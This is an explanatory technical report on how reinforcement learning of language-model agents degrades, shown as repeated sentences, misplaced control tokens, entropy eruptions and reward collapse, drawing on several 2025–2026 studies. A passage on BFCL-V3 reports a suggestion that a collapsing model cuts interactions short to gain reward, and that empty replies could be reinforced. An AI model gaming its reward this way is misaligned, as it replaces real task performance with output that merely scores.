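# Repeated sentences and misused control tokens as signs of failing reinforcement learning in language-model agents

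## How agents are trained by reinforcement learning and what the two signs are

A language-model agent is a large language model that works through a task by repeatedly writing text, calling tools such as a search engine, and reading the results until the task ends. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, and an update after each round makes the better attempts more probable. When this training fails, average reward may stop rising, or drop to zero, while the model's text gets worse. Two symptoms in that text are easy to count. The model repeats whole sentences within one response, and it misplaces the special markers that separate a tool call from ordinary prose or one turn from the next.

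The first sign is repeated sentences. Suppose a user asks a shopping agent for waterproof hiking boots under $80. On a product page the agent writes: "The boots cost $74. I should check that they are waterproof. I should check that they are waterproof. I should check that they are waterproof. I should check that they are waterproof." Then it clicks "Buy", which may still be the right choice. The sentence duplication ratio is the share of sentences in a response that occur more than once in it. Here four of the five sentences do, so the ratio is 80 per cent.

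On another attempt, the same agent tries to search the shop. It writes the marker that opens a tool call, the name of the tool, and the start of a query, "waterproof hik". It then writes the marker that ends its turn, which stops generation. The software around the model cannot run the search because the tool call has an unfinished argument and no closing marker.

Li, Im and Li (2026), in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, observed both symptoms during agent training, often together with stalled or falling reward. They call such output "toxic", using the word for degenerate text rather than in its usual sense of abusive language. Their instructions to GPT-4 for grading samples defined toxicity as nonsense, repetition, meaningless filler or a severe loss of grounding in the task.

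### The tasks

Four test environments recur in this research. ALFWorld is a simulated household described in text, where the agent might have to find a mug, heat it and put it away. WebShop is a mock online store with 1.1 million products and some 12,000 written shopping requests. In search-based question answering, which *Search-R1* (2025) uses, the model can query a search engine several times before it answers. BFCL-V3, a version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, gives the model software functions for tasks such as booking flights or posting messages. The user makes follow-up requests during the conversation.

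Li and colleagues trained agents on the first three. Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, used the fourth. Their settings differ in ways that affect how much a malformed action costs:

| Environment | Longest attempt | Reward for success | Reward for failure | Penalty for a malformed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
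| ALFWorld | 25 steps | 10 | 0 | −0.1 |
| WebShop | 10 steps | 10 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Search-based question answering | 3 turns | 1 | 0 | −0.01 |
| BFCL-V3 | 30 turns | 1 | 0 | none |

The BFCL-V3 reward is 1 if the agent passes two automated checks and 0 otherwise. The first check compares the final state of the simulated systems with the correct state, and the second compares the agent's sequence of calls with a minimal correct sequence.

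### One training step

The policy is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over what it writes next. A trajectory, or rollout, is one complete attempt at a task, including the model's text, its tool calls and the environment's replies. Most of the runs in this report use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced for mathematics problems. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied it to whole multi-turn trajectories.

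At the start of a step, the training software takes one task and starts several copies of its environment from the same state (eight in Li and colleagues' ALFWorld and WebShop runs). The model attempts the task in every copy, and the attempts diverge because it samples its words at random from the policy. Wolfe explains in *Agentic RL* that each attempt needs its own isolated copy because an agent that edits a file or a database entry would otherwise affect the other attempts. During an attempt, generation pauses when the model produces the marker that closes a tool call. A program parses the call, runs it and adds the result to the model's context, and the model then continues. The attempt ends when the agent finishes or reaches the step limit.

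The software then scores each trajectory and compares it with the others in its group. For trajectory *i* with reward *r<sub>i</sub>*, in a group of *G*, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

A positive advantage means that the trajectory did better than its group's average. The rewards of WebShop give these values for some possible groups of eight:

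| Group | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Two successes, six failures | 10, 10, and six of 0 | +1.73 for a success, −0.58 for a failure |
| The same, but one failure contains a malformed action | 10, 10, five of 0, and −0.1 | +1.73, −0.57, and −0.60 for the malformed one |
| Eight failures, one with a malformed action | seven of 0, and −0.1 | +0.38, and −2.65 for the malformed one |
| Eight successes | eight of 10 | 0 for all |

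These figures use the population standard deviation. The sample standard deviation, which divides by *G* − 1 instead of *G*, would make them about 6 per cent smaller. In the last row the formula would divide zero by zero, so implementations such as the one in *OR Else* (2026) add a small constant to the denominator.

In the middle rows, the effect of the format penalty depends on whether any attempt succeeds. When some do, the 0.1 penalty barely changes a failed attempt's advantage, from −0.57 to −0.60. When all attempts fail, the same penalty produces the largest advantage in the table in absolute value, and seven failed trajectories receive a positive advantage only because their actions are well formed. This happens because the method divides by the group's spread. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, warn that this division gives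 very easy and very hard tasks disproportionate influence, and they also test a version without it.

Finally the update changes the model's parameters θ. In the simplified form that Li and colleagues analyse, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

where π<sub>θ</sub>(*y<sub>i</sub>* | *x*) is the likelihood of trajectory *y<sub>i</sub>* for task *x*: the probability that the policy would write exactly that text. It is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens, the words and word fragments in which the model writes, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. Minimising the loss pushes up the likelihood of trajectories with positive advantage and pushes down the rest. Text that the model did not write needs separate treatment, and *Search-R1* leaves the tokens of retrieved passages out of the calculation.

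The full GRPO objective limits changes to the policy in two ways. First, it limits how much a single update can gain from any token. The algorithm divides the token's new probability by its old one and clips this ratio to a band around 1. With a band of 0.8 to 1.2, for example, raising a well-rewarded token's probability by more than a fifth brings no further gain. Second, the objective penalizes distance between the policy and a reference model, usually the model from which training started. The penalty's weight was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, 0.01 in Li and colleagues' ALFWorld and WebShop runs, and 0.0001 in those of Hao and colleagues, which left the policy much freer to drift from the reference model.

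When only the outcome is rewarded, GRPO gives every token in a trajectory the same advantage. If the hiking-boot purchase succeeds in a group like the first in the table, the click on "Buy" receives an advantage of +1.73, and so does each copy of the repeated sentence.

Feng and colleagues designed a variant, GiGPO, to assign credit more finely. It keeps the comparison of whole trajectories and adds a second one between single steps. Agents often come back to a state they have already seen, such as the same page of search results, so the algorithm collects all the actions that any attempt in the group took from that state and compares what followed. In the example that Feng and colleagues give from WebShop, one attempt opens the wrong item, returns to the results, opens the right one and succeeds, while another clicks through to the next page and fails. Later rewards count for less, so the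 right item ranks first, the wrong item second and the next page last. The advantage of an action is then the sum

$$A = A^{E} + \omega A^{S}$$

of the trajectory's advantage *A<sup>E</sup>* and the step's advantage *A<sup>S</sup>*, with the weight ω set to 1. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, success on WebShop was 56.8 per cent with GRPO and 67.4 per cent with the version of GiGPO that omits the division by the spread. GiGPO still works on whole actions, however. All the tokens that the model writes in one step, the reasoning as well as the click, share one advantage.

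### Why markers matter more to an agent than to a chatbot

The markers in the second symptom are control tokens. The developers of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models and the basis of many of these experiments, compare them to keywords in a programming language. Each one represents a specific function instead of human text. One marks the start of a turn and another marks its end. Qwen's models also have markers around each tool call and each tool's reply. Qwen's *Key Concepts* explains that most software also uses the end-of-turn token as the signal to stop generating, because it has no separate concept of a turn.

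When a chatbot misplaces a control token, its reply contains a stray symbol or breaks off, but a human reader can usually still understand it. A parser reads an agent's output, and it needs an opening marker, a correctly structured call and a closing marker. If any of these is wrong, the action does not happen. The risk of an error grows with the number of calls in a task. If a model places its markers correctly in 99 calls out of 100, and its errors are independent, an attempt with 30 calls will be free of marker errors only 74 per cent of the time.

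The consequences of an error depend on the environment. In WebShop the agent loses a tenth of a point and one of its ten steps, but can try again. In BFCL-V3 a call that never runs can leave the final state wrong, and the agent then loses the whole reward. Broken trajectories can even crash the training program. *PyVision-RL* (2026), a project on agents that work with images, avoided this by filtering out such trajectories before the update.

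Li and colleagues call a trajectory valid if every tool call in it follows the required format. They distinguish this from correctness, which concerns the final answer. Misused control tokens can make a trajectory invalid, and software can detect this automatically. Hao and colleagues sort outputs into four states, ranging from a healthy tool call or reply to an output that contains almost nothing but markers. Repeated sentences don't make a trajectory invalid, and neither the parser nor a reward for the outcome detects them, so someone has to count them separately.

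Format is also among the first things reinforcement learning changes. Ordinary training text contains few examples of an agent's tool-call syntax, and in Li and colleagues' runs the share of valid actions rose sharply in the first steps and then levelled off. Their Llama 3.2 models could not produce any valid trajectories at first, so the researchers trained these models on agent data before starting reinforcement learning. A model that misuses control tokens late in a run has therefore usually lost a skill it had earlier.

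### Entropy, stagnation and collapse

Policy entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible outputs:

$$H = -\sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Entropy is 0.69 (with natural logarithms) for a choice between two equally likely tokens, and 0.06 when the odds are 99 to 1. It normally falls early in training, as the policy concentrates on formats and actions that work. Li and colleagues found that in agent training it often rises sharply again afterwards. They call this an entropy eruption, and they saw the two symptoms during these periods.

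Reward stagnation is a period in which average reward stops rising. Collapse is a fall in average reward to near zero from which training does not recover by itself. For example, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters ended with a success rate of zero when trained with GRPO on WebShop. The exact point at which a collapse begins is a matter of convention. *RAGEN-2* (2026) stops a run early if success on held-out tasks stays below 1 per cent for five evaluations in a row, or if the variance of rewards stays below a tenth of its initial level for five iterations. The second rule can also stop a successful run, because variance shrinks when every attempt succeeds.

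Stagnation is even harder to interpret, since healthy runs also level off, for example when the agent has learned the tasks. In an ALFWorld run by Feng and colleagues, success levelled off above 80 per cent once the eight attempts in each group behaved alike. Such a plateau partly sustains itself, because a group in which all attempts earn the same reward provides no learning signal, as the last row of the table of advantages shows. A group of eight identical failures provides none either, so the lack of a signal does not show whether the agent has mastered the tasks or cannot do them.

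A limit on response length can also hold reward down. *rStar2-Agent* (2025) trained a model to solve mathematics problems with tools, and first capped responses at about 8,000 tokens. After 300 steps, roughly a tenth of the attempts still reached the cap, and both training reward and test scores had levelled off. The paper then raised the cap to 12,000 tokens and continued training. Later it removed the problems that the model had solved in all eight of its attempts.

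A flat reward curve can also hide a change from ordinary saturation to something worse. This may have happened in some of Li and colleagues' ALFWorld runs, where entropy began to climb after reward had already plateaued.

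## Repeated sentences counted during training

Li and colleagues counted repeated sentences at different points in training and compared the counts with policy entropy and reward. They trained four instruction-tuned models (Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion) using both GRPO and GiGPO. The main environments were ALFWorld and WebShop, with search-based question answering as a further check. The experiments were small by current standards, each running on two GPUs.

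### How the researchers counted

The researchers sampled 1,024 trajectories at different checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through a run, and calculated the sentence duplication ratio. The paper defines this as the fraction of sentences repeated within the same response, but it is unclear whether the first copy of a sentence counts. In the hiking-boots example, the ratio is 80 per cent if the first copy counts and 60 per cent otherwise.

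A more important ambiguity is that the paper uses "response" sometimes for what the model writes in one step, which has a limit of 512 tokens, and sometimes for a whole trajectory. Suppose a shopping agent takes five steps, and at each step it writes "I need waterproof boots under $80" followed by three new sentences. The duplication ratio is zero if counted step by step, but 25 per cent if counted over the whole trajectory, because five of the 20 sentences are repeats. Yet restating the goal at each step is reasonable and may even help. The whole-trajectory ratio could also rise simply because attempts take more steps.

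Sampling noise is a smaller worry. If each checkpoint has 1,024 independent trajectories, the standard error of the average ratio is at most 1.6 percentage points, however the ratios are distributed.

The researchers also measured a hallucination rate, which is how often the agent selects a product attribute that does not appear on the web page. For example, the agent might choose navy boots when the page offers only black and brown. This measure applies only to WebShop because it requires product pages.

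Both measures rose markedly while entropy was erupting, across different models and with both training algorithms. Li and colleagues plot the increases without stating percentages, so they show when repetition rises but not by how much. Repeating a sentence and inventing a colour are quite different faults, so their joint increase suggests a general loss of quality. A verbal habit alone would not explain the invented colours.

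### Three phases of entropy

In the first phase, entropy falls as the model learns the required format. A lemma in the paper links this fall to the reward, which a correct answer doesn't receive if its format is wrong. The Llama models, which had already trained on agent data, largely skipped this phase in ALFWorld and WebShop. They started reinforcement learning with more valid actions and higher rewards, after much of the usual fall in entropy had already happened.

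In the second phase, the eruption, entropy rises sharply, and repeated sentences and hallucinated attributes become more common. The average log-probabilities of correct trajectories and of valid ones both fell. In ALFWorld, the log-probability of valid trajectories declined gradually, while in search it dropped sharply late in training and only partly recovered.

This fall in log-probability is weaker evidence than it looks, because it partly measures the same thing as the rise in entropy. Entropy is the average of −log π over the policy's own samples. When nearly all samples are valid, the average log-probability of the valid ones is therefore close to negative entropy, apart from differences in how the two averages treat length, so it has to fall when entropy rises. The log-probability of correct trajectories is more informative, because only some samples are correct and their likelihood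 could in principle have risen while entropy grew.

In the third phase, entropy falls. The flatter distribution produces more varied attempts, the likelihood of correct trajectories recovers, and the policy concentrates on them again. According to Li and colleagues, this concentration leads to the next eruption because updates on very similar trajectories interfere with one another. The cycle repeats for as long as training continues.

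Training on single-turn problems, such as mathematics questions that the model answers in one go, usually follows another course. Entropy drops sharply at the start, and performance levels off as it runs out. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* describes this with an equation fitted to many runs:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Here *R* is performance, *H* is entropy, and *a* and *b* are constants. With a positive *a*, performance improves as entropy falls and reaches its ceiling, *b* − *a*, when entropy is zero. On this curve, any later rise in entropy would come with worse performance. The ALFWorld runs did not fit the curve, because entropy rose while reward stayed at its plateau.

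### What remains after an eruption

Repeated sentences often remained common after entropy had fallen back, and in some cases they became more common. The rate of format errors could also rise while entropy was falling. A return to low entropy therefore doesn't show that the text has recovered.

Li and colleagues attribute this persistence to how reward works. During an eruption, the model samples more degenerate text, and some attempts containing it still succeed. The update then reinforces everything in those attempts.

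The sizes of the rewards make this plausible. For example, a WebShop group of eight might contain three clean successes, one success that includes a malformed action, and four failures. Each clean success receives a reward of 10 and an advantage of +1.005, the success with the malformed action receives 9.9 and +0.985, and each failure receives 0 and −1.000. The malformed action therefore reduces the trajectory's advantage by only about 2 per cent relative to a clean success, and repeating a sentence carries no penalty.

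This accounts well for why repetition persists, but it is less clear why repetition would grow. The same update makes repeated sentences in failed attempts less likely, so if repetition is equally common in successes and failures, the two effects should roughly cancel. Repetition would grow if successful attempts contained more of it than failed ones. That could happen by chance in groups of eight, and the next round of training would then start from a policy that repeats itself more. Comparing the duplication ratios of successful and failed attempts within the same groups would test this.

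The evidence on control tokens is less specific. Li and colleagues list the incorrect use of special tokens among the patterns that emerge during eruptions, but they plot a general rate of format errors. Their definition of a valid tool call also requires correct syntax and arguments of the expected type. A rising error rate could therefore mean that the model leaves out closing markers, or that it writes "eighty" where the shop's software expects a number.

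### Reward in the three environments

Entropy rose late in training in all three environments, but its relation to reward varied by environment. The descriptions below cover runs with the two smallest models, Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion).

| Environment | Entropy | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Fairly steady at first, then a noticeable rise in the middle and late stages | Already on a plateau when entropy rises |
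| WebShop | A sharp late escalation | Stagnates, or falls to zero after the spike (Llama 3.2 1B) |
| Search-based question answering | A clear burst | Enters a plateau at about the time of the burst |

In ALFWorld, reward stopped rising before entropy began to rise sharply. If repeated sentences increased along with entropy there, as they did where the researchers counted them, they came too late to have started the plateau, though they might have helped prolong it. The paper says the duplication results hold across models and algorithms, but doesn't say the same about environments. The accompanying hallucination measure exists only for WebShop, so the counts may come from WebShop alone. In that case, repetition would be linked to reward in the other two environments only indirectly, through entropy, which rose with repetition in WebShop and near reward plateaus in the other two.

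Repetition is a more plausible cause of the collapse of Llama 3.2 1B on WebShop, where entropy spiked and then reward fell abruptly to zero. An agent that fills its 512 tokens with repeated sentences may never reach the action it should take. But a series of bad updates could equally have damaged both the agent's writing and its choice of products, which would make repetition a symptom, and the curves would look the same in either case.

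The final success rates show how unusual this collapse was:

| Model | ALFWorld, GRPO | ALFWorld, GiGPO | WebShop, GRPO | WebShop, GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 82.6% | 85.4% | 0% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 87.2% | 87.0% | 73.0% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91.1% | 92.3% | 63.3% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.0% | 89.6% | 77.0% | 75.0% |

Seven of the eight WebShop runs ended with success rates between 63 and 77 per cent. The model that collapsed under GRPO reached 75 per cent under GiGPO, so neither its size nor its earlier training on agent data made collapse inevitable. Most of these agents can evidently go through an eruption, and the repetition that comes with it, without collapsing.

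Final scores may also hide problems that are visible in the agents' training text. In ALFWorld and WebShop, the researchers sampled at a temperature of 1.0 during training and 0.4 during validation. A lower temperature makes likely tokens even more likely. If a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent at a temperature of 1.0, the first token's probability rises to 89 per cent at 0.4. Much of the unlikely text produced during an eruption in training would therefore not appear in validation, unless the model had come to assign it a high probability.

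Small differences within the table mean little, because it gives one figure for each combination, with no spread across repeated runs, and the researchers fixed the environment's random seed at 0. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model finished below the 1.5-billion one on ALFWorld with GRPO, although a larger model would be expected to do better. Results also vary between research groups. Feng and colleagues, whose settings these runs mostly follow, measured a success rate 16 points lower than the table's for GRPO on WebShop with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The total loss of reward in one run is far too large to dismiss as noise of this kind, but one run is not enough to estimate how often such a collapse would recur.

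### Repetition in other agents

Entropy has also risen sharply in agent training outside this study. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes successive versions of a search agent that Verma trained on one or a few GPUs. Entropy collapsed in the first version and exploded in the second and third. In the fifth, it rose and fell by smaller and smaller amounts.

Repetition can also occur when entropy is low. Once a model has begun to copy an earlier sentence, its next word is usually easy to predict, so copying tends to lower average entropy. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains agents to research questions using text and images, reports that entropy fell sharply while reward was still below the level it could eventually reach. Further updates then brought little improvement, and the agent increasingly repeated a narrow set of research behaviours. It could keep producing long trajectories and using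 up tool calls while following nearly the same search path each time. Monitoring only for eruptions would miss this pattern, which the paper calls premature entropy collapse. The paper diagnoses it only when a sustained fall in entropy coincides with a plateau in reward.

The duplication ratio could also miss an agent that repeats an action without repeating a sentence within a response. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example from a household task in which the agent must cool a mug. The agent kept issuing a command to go where it already was. The environment answered "Nothing happens." in 31 of the 50 steps, and the agent ran out of steps with the mug still warm. If each response contains the command only once, a count within responses finds no repetition. The paper instead counts duplicate observations, meaning replies from the environment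 that the agent has already received in the same episode. In episodes with more duplicates, the agent explored less, as measured by how evenly its observations were spread over different states.

Repetition of actions can also decline during training. *PaperGuide* (2026) trains small models to find information in scientific papers, and scores each trajectory by its most frequent action:

$$\text{Repetition Score} = -0.1 \times (N_{\max} - 1)$$

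*N*<sub>max</sub> is the number of times the agent performs that action, and two actions count as the same only if their function and parameters are identical. An agent that runs one search four times scores −0.3. Repetition fell steadily over training. The agent still returned to the same retrieval tool often, but with a different query, so those calls do not count as repetition. *PaperGuide* attributes part of the improvement to its training method, which makes unproductive loops less likely by optimizing the agent's plan separately from its solution.

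## Misused control tokens counted during training

Hao and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, on BFCL-V3 and sorted the models' outputs during training by how they used control tokens. They counted misplaced control tokens directly, whereas Li and colleagues plotted only a general rate of format errors.

The training set contained 300 tasks, 100 from each of three categories. In the Base category, the agent has everything it needs. In the second category, a necessary function is missing, and in the third, the user leaves out a necessary detail, such as a password. Hao and colleagues tested the models on other tasks from these categories and on a fourth category, Long Context, whose tasks were too long for training. Training lasted 300 steps with a batch size of 60. If each batch contained 60 tasks, the agents went through the training set 60 times.

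### Four kinds of output

| State | What the output contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy tool call | A valid call between an opening and a closing marker, with no stray markers | Opening marker, `{"name": "search", "arguments": {}}`, closing marker, end-of-turn marker |
| Healthy response | Coherent prose and an end-of-turn marker, with no tool-call markers | "The answer can be derived by first querying the database", end-of-turn marker |
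| Polluted text | Prose or a call with missing, extra or misplaced markers | "The result is", opening marker, end-of-turn marker |
| Collapsed output | Almost nothing except markers | Opening marker, end-of-turn marker |

The main text and the appendix define collapsed outputs slightly differently. In the main text, they are minimal sequences such as the example in the table. In the appendix, they are only those outputs that consist entirely of the end-of-turn marker, or whose tool calls have all shrunk to that marker. The appendix also lists a missing closing marker as a kind of pollution, so the example in the table could count as either polluted or collapsed. This makes the boundary between the two unhealthy states uncertain, but it doesn't affect their combined frequency.

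Early in training, Qwen2.5 kept tool calls separate from prose and produced structurally valid outputs. Fragments of tool-call markers then appeared more and more often in ordinary replies. Later, most outputs were just an opening tool-call marker followed by the end-of-turn marker. Hao and colleagues plot these frequencies but don't give the numbers, so the order of events is clearer than the exact proportions.

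*Maco-RL* (2026) reports a similar breakdown in another training run. At step 93, one trajectory earned the full reward despite 90 parser rejections in 144 turns. By step 95, the parser was rejecting calls in all 256 trajectories from the same group of tasks, and in 94.3 per cent of the agent's turns. This count is broader than Hao and colleagues' because parsers reject calls for many reasons, but it shows that malformed calls can spread to most of an agent's turns within a few updates.

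The appendix suggests that a collapsing model cuts the interaction short to gain reward or avoid penalties. The BFCL-V3 reward has no penalties, and a trajectory in which the agent never makes a necessary call earns 0. But an empty turn could sometimes help earn reward. For example, when the user has left out a password, the agent should ask for it and make no call. The reward depends on the final state and the sequence of calls, not on the wording of the reply, so an output with only an end-of-turn marker would score the same as a question. If the agent then handled the remaining turns correctly, the update would reinforce the empty reply along with the rest of the trajectory. Counting collapsed outputs separately for turns that need a call and turns that don't would show whether this happened.

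### The fall in reward and the rise in KL divergence

As Qwen2.5 collapsed, its reward dropped suddenly, and its KL divergence rose sharply and stayed high. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

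The KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is zero when the two assign the same probabilities, and it grows when the policy often writes things that the reference model would rarely write. Suppose the reference model has a 0.1 per cent probability of ending its turn just after opening a tool call, and training raises the policy's probability to 90 per cent. The divergence at that position is about 5.9. If the policy instead moves from an even choice between two synonyms to a 70–30 preference, the divergence is only 0.08.

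A model moves away from its reference even when it learns something useful, so a rise in KL divergence doesn't by itself mean that training is failing. The average per token also depends on the length of the output. A divergence of 5.9 at one position adds 0.03 to the average for a 200-token reply that otherwise matches the reference, but almost 3 to the average for a two-token output. Part of the spike may therefore come from outputs becoming very short.

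The link to reward is more direct. When the model opens a tool call and immediately ends its turn, no tool runs, and the task usually fails. If every attempt in a group fails this way, the group provides no learning signal, and only the KL penalty pulls the model back towards its earlier behaviour. With the penalty's weight of 0.0001, even a divergence of 5.9 would add a penalty of only 0.0006, compared with a reward of 1 for a solved task. It is therefore unsurprising that the runs did not recover by themselves.

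By the end of training with GRPO alone, the average score on BFCL-V3 had fallen from 3.5 to 0 out of 100 for Qwen2.5 and from 12.5 to 1.5 for Qwen3. Both models were weak to begin with, so their scores had little room to fall and they had few successes to learn from. If every task had a 3.5 per cent chance of success, about three quarters of groups of eight attempts would contain no successes. Hao and colleagues describe Qwen3's instability as milder than Qwen2.5's, although its final score was almost as low.

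### The same model in two call formats

A score of zero could mean that the model has forgotten how to choose tools and fill in their arguments, or that it still knows how but can no longer write a call in the required format. To distinguish between these explanations, Hao and colleagues used ACEBench, another tool-use benchmark, which contains tools that the models had not seen in training. They ran it once with ACEBench's own call template and once with Qwen's native format, which the model had used during training.

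| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Adjust | Switch | Single function | Multi-turn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACEBench's format, before training | 38 | 20 | 46 | 0 | 26.00 |
| ACEBench's format, after GRPO | 32 | 24 | 43 | 0 | 24.75 |
| Native format, before training | 40 | 32 | 52 | 2.5 | 31.6 |
| Native format, after GRPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The trained model lost all of its function-calling performance in its native format but almost none in the unfamiliar one. Its weights were identical in both tests, so it must still have been able to pick a suitable function and supply the arguments. This fits the idea that training had damaged its use of particular markers. The native format requires an opening marker, and the model has learned to end its turn after writing it.

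Two other models from the same study support this reading. One received hints while generating its training attempts and also ended at 0 on BFCL-V3. It scored 22.50 on ACEBench in the unfamiliar format and 0 in the native one. The other, trained by supervised fine-tuning on BFCL data, showed the opposite pattern, scoring 24.1 in the native format and 0 in the unfamiliar one. Changing the format alone can evidently reduce a model's score to zero.

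The test provides little evidence about multi-turn ability, which is a large gap in the argument because the BFCL-V3 tasks are multi-turn. The untrained model scored 0 on multi-turn tasks in the unfamiliar format and 2.5 in the native one, so it had almost no ability to lose. The results also don't show that reinforcement learning taught the model anything that the broken format then hid, since the trained model's average score was no higher than the untrained model's in either format. A stronger test would start from a model that can already solve many multi-turn tasks and, after a collapse, give it the original BFCL-V3 tasks in a different call format.

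### Thinking markers in Qwen3

Hao and colleagues attribute one of the Qwen3 collapses to a mismatch between the prompts used in supervised fine-tuning and those used in reinforcement learning. Qwen3 can write out its reasoning between two thinking markers before it acts. To switch this off, the software inserts an empty pair of markers for the model to continue from. The researchers inserted this pair before every action during reinforcement learning, but their fine-tuning examples went straight to the tool call. The model had therefore learned to write tool calls without the empty pair and then had to write them after it.

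The scores are consistent with this account. Qwen3 scored 20 on BFCL-V3 after supervised fine-tuning on BFCL data, then fell to 0 after reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5, which has no thinking mode, scored 17.25 after the same two stages. Hao and colleagues also compared reward curves with and without the thinking markers and concluded that the mismatch was the main cause.

A conflict between the prompts and the fine-tuning examples cannot explain every collapse, though. Qwen3 also fell to 1.5 with GRPO alone, when there were no fine-tuning examples, and Qwen2.5 collapsed without any thinking markers.

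The Qwen3 runs may have contained a second mismatch. During updates, the researchers removed the empty pair and optimized only what the model had generated. This was harmless if they only excluded the pair from the loss, but if they removed it from the context, the update calculated each tool call's probability using a different prompt from the one used to generate it.

Older formats can also persist through fine-tuning. *ParaVT* (2026), a project on agents that analyse video, trained a Qwen3-VL model on calls with an unfamiliar tag in place of Qwen's usual opening marker. The model wrote the new tag in only 1.8 per cent of its attempts and the usual marker in 5.4 per cent, although the fine-tuning examples never contained the usual marker. A model with two competing formats can mix their markers even if its reward function and update rule work correctly.

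### Errors in templates and tokenization

Prompt mismatches can arise at any turn of an agent's trajectory. A chat template is a short program that turns a list of messages into one string, with markers for turns, tool calls and reasoning. A tokenizer then converts the string into tokens. In its guide *No Token Left Behind* (2026), LMSYS, a group that builds open-source software for language models, states that to keep training consistent, the input for each turn must begin with the exact sequence of tokens the model had read and written by the end of the previous turn.

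One way to break this rule is to convert the model's output to text and back. A model might write "having" as the tokens "h" and "aving", while the tokenizer splits the same word into "hav" and "ing". *No More Retokenization Drift*, an October 2025 post from vLLM (a widely used program for running language models), describes how this affects training. The text and its reward are the same, but the update changes the probability of tokens that the model never chose.

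The software also parses each tool call into a structured object and later writes it back into the model's context, sometimes with different spacing. According to vLLM, a parser may also correct a malformed call, so that training doesn't penalize the model's mistake.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, found that this leniency affected training. They trained a four-billion-parameter coding agent on 160 tasks and gave no reward to trajectories with invalid tool calls. However, they checked the output only after the parser had processed it, and the check missed six of 13 malformed test cases. Success rose to 74.5 per cent, but after 42 passes through the tasks the run began to collapse and showed format problems. A run that also checked the raw output held at around 80 per cent success and did not collapse. When they repeated the experiment with other parts of the software corrected,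 the run with the weaker check collapsed again.

Chat templates can also delete control tokens. *Token-In, Token-Out Done Right* (2026), a guide published on Hugging Face, tested the templates of 19 model families by adding a tool's reply to a conversation. Eighteen left the earlier text unchanged. The exception was Qwen3's template, which puts an empty pair of thinking markers before a tool call but omits the pair once the tool has replied. Hao and colleagues' Qwen3 agent wrote its calls after such a pair, so if their software rebuilt the conversation with this template, the earlier calls would have appeared in the agent's history without it.

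Longer pieces of text can disappear too. LMSYS notes that the default templates of Qwen3 and Kimi K2 remove all reasoning that precedes the latest user message. When the model makes a malformed tool call, some agent software reports the error in a user message, such as "Parse failed", so a single bad call can erase the reasoning that led up to it.

*AT²PO* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that such errors can make training collapse. When the researchers reproduced an earlier method for training search agents, runs with Qwen3 models often collapsed very early. The software converted the model's outputs to text, added the search results, and tokenized the whole sequence again before each update. The researchers changed it to keep the original tokens. In the comparison they show, which uses a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, entropy and update size then remained steady and training did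 not collapse. They did not report whether the failing agents misused control tokens, so the experiment links the software error to collapse but not to that misuse.

Dong and Qin (2026) report measurements in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* that make such a large effect surprising. They converted four models' outputs on arithmetic and mathematics problems to text and back. This changed up to 5.2 per cent of the outputs in a setting, but never more than 0.08 per cent of the tokens. They then split tokens on purpose to measure how much this affects an update. Splitting about one token in 25 moved the update 0.556 times as far as replacing the whole batch of training examples, but that rate is about 50 times the highest they found in ordinary outputs. In a training experiment with a tenth of the tokens split, accuracy was 1.6 percentage points lower on average, with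 a 95 per cent interval from 3.8 points lower to 1.2 points higher.

Agents may be more vulnerable than these single-turn models. The agents in *AT²PO* could make up to six tool calls, and a changed token changes the context for everything after it. Dong and Qin also found that re-rendering messages usually changes the text itself. The text stayed the same in only two of six cases when they reapplied a chat template, and in none of nine when they rewrote a tool call. They did not measure how such changes affect an update. On present evidence, deleted markers and rewritten calls are more likely to do serious damage than an occasional word split in a different place.

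Models can misuse control tokens even when they are not being trained. *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon* (2026) describes a model whose template discards its built-in instructions for using tools whenever a developer adds a system message. Requests that need several tool calls then produce malformed text. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8-27B wrote the end-of-turn marker in the middle of its reasoning in 11 of 26 requests on a set of visual puzzles, and the software returned an empty answer each time. Blocking the marker during reasoning fixed the problem. A snapshot of these outputs would look much like one from the polluted and collapsed states in Hao and colleagues' runs.

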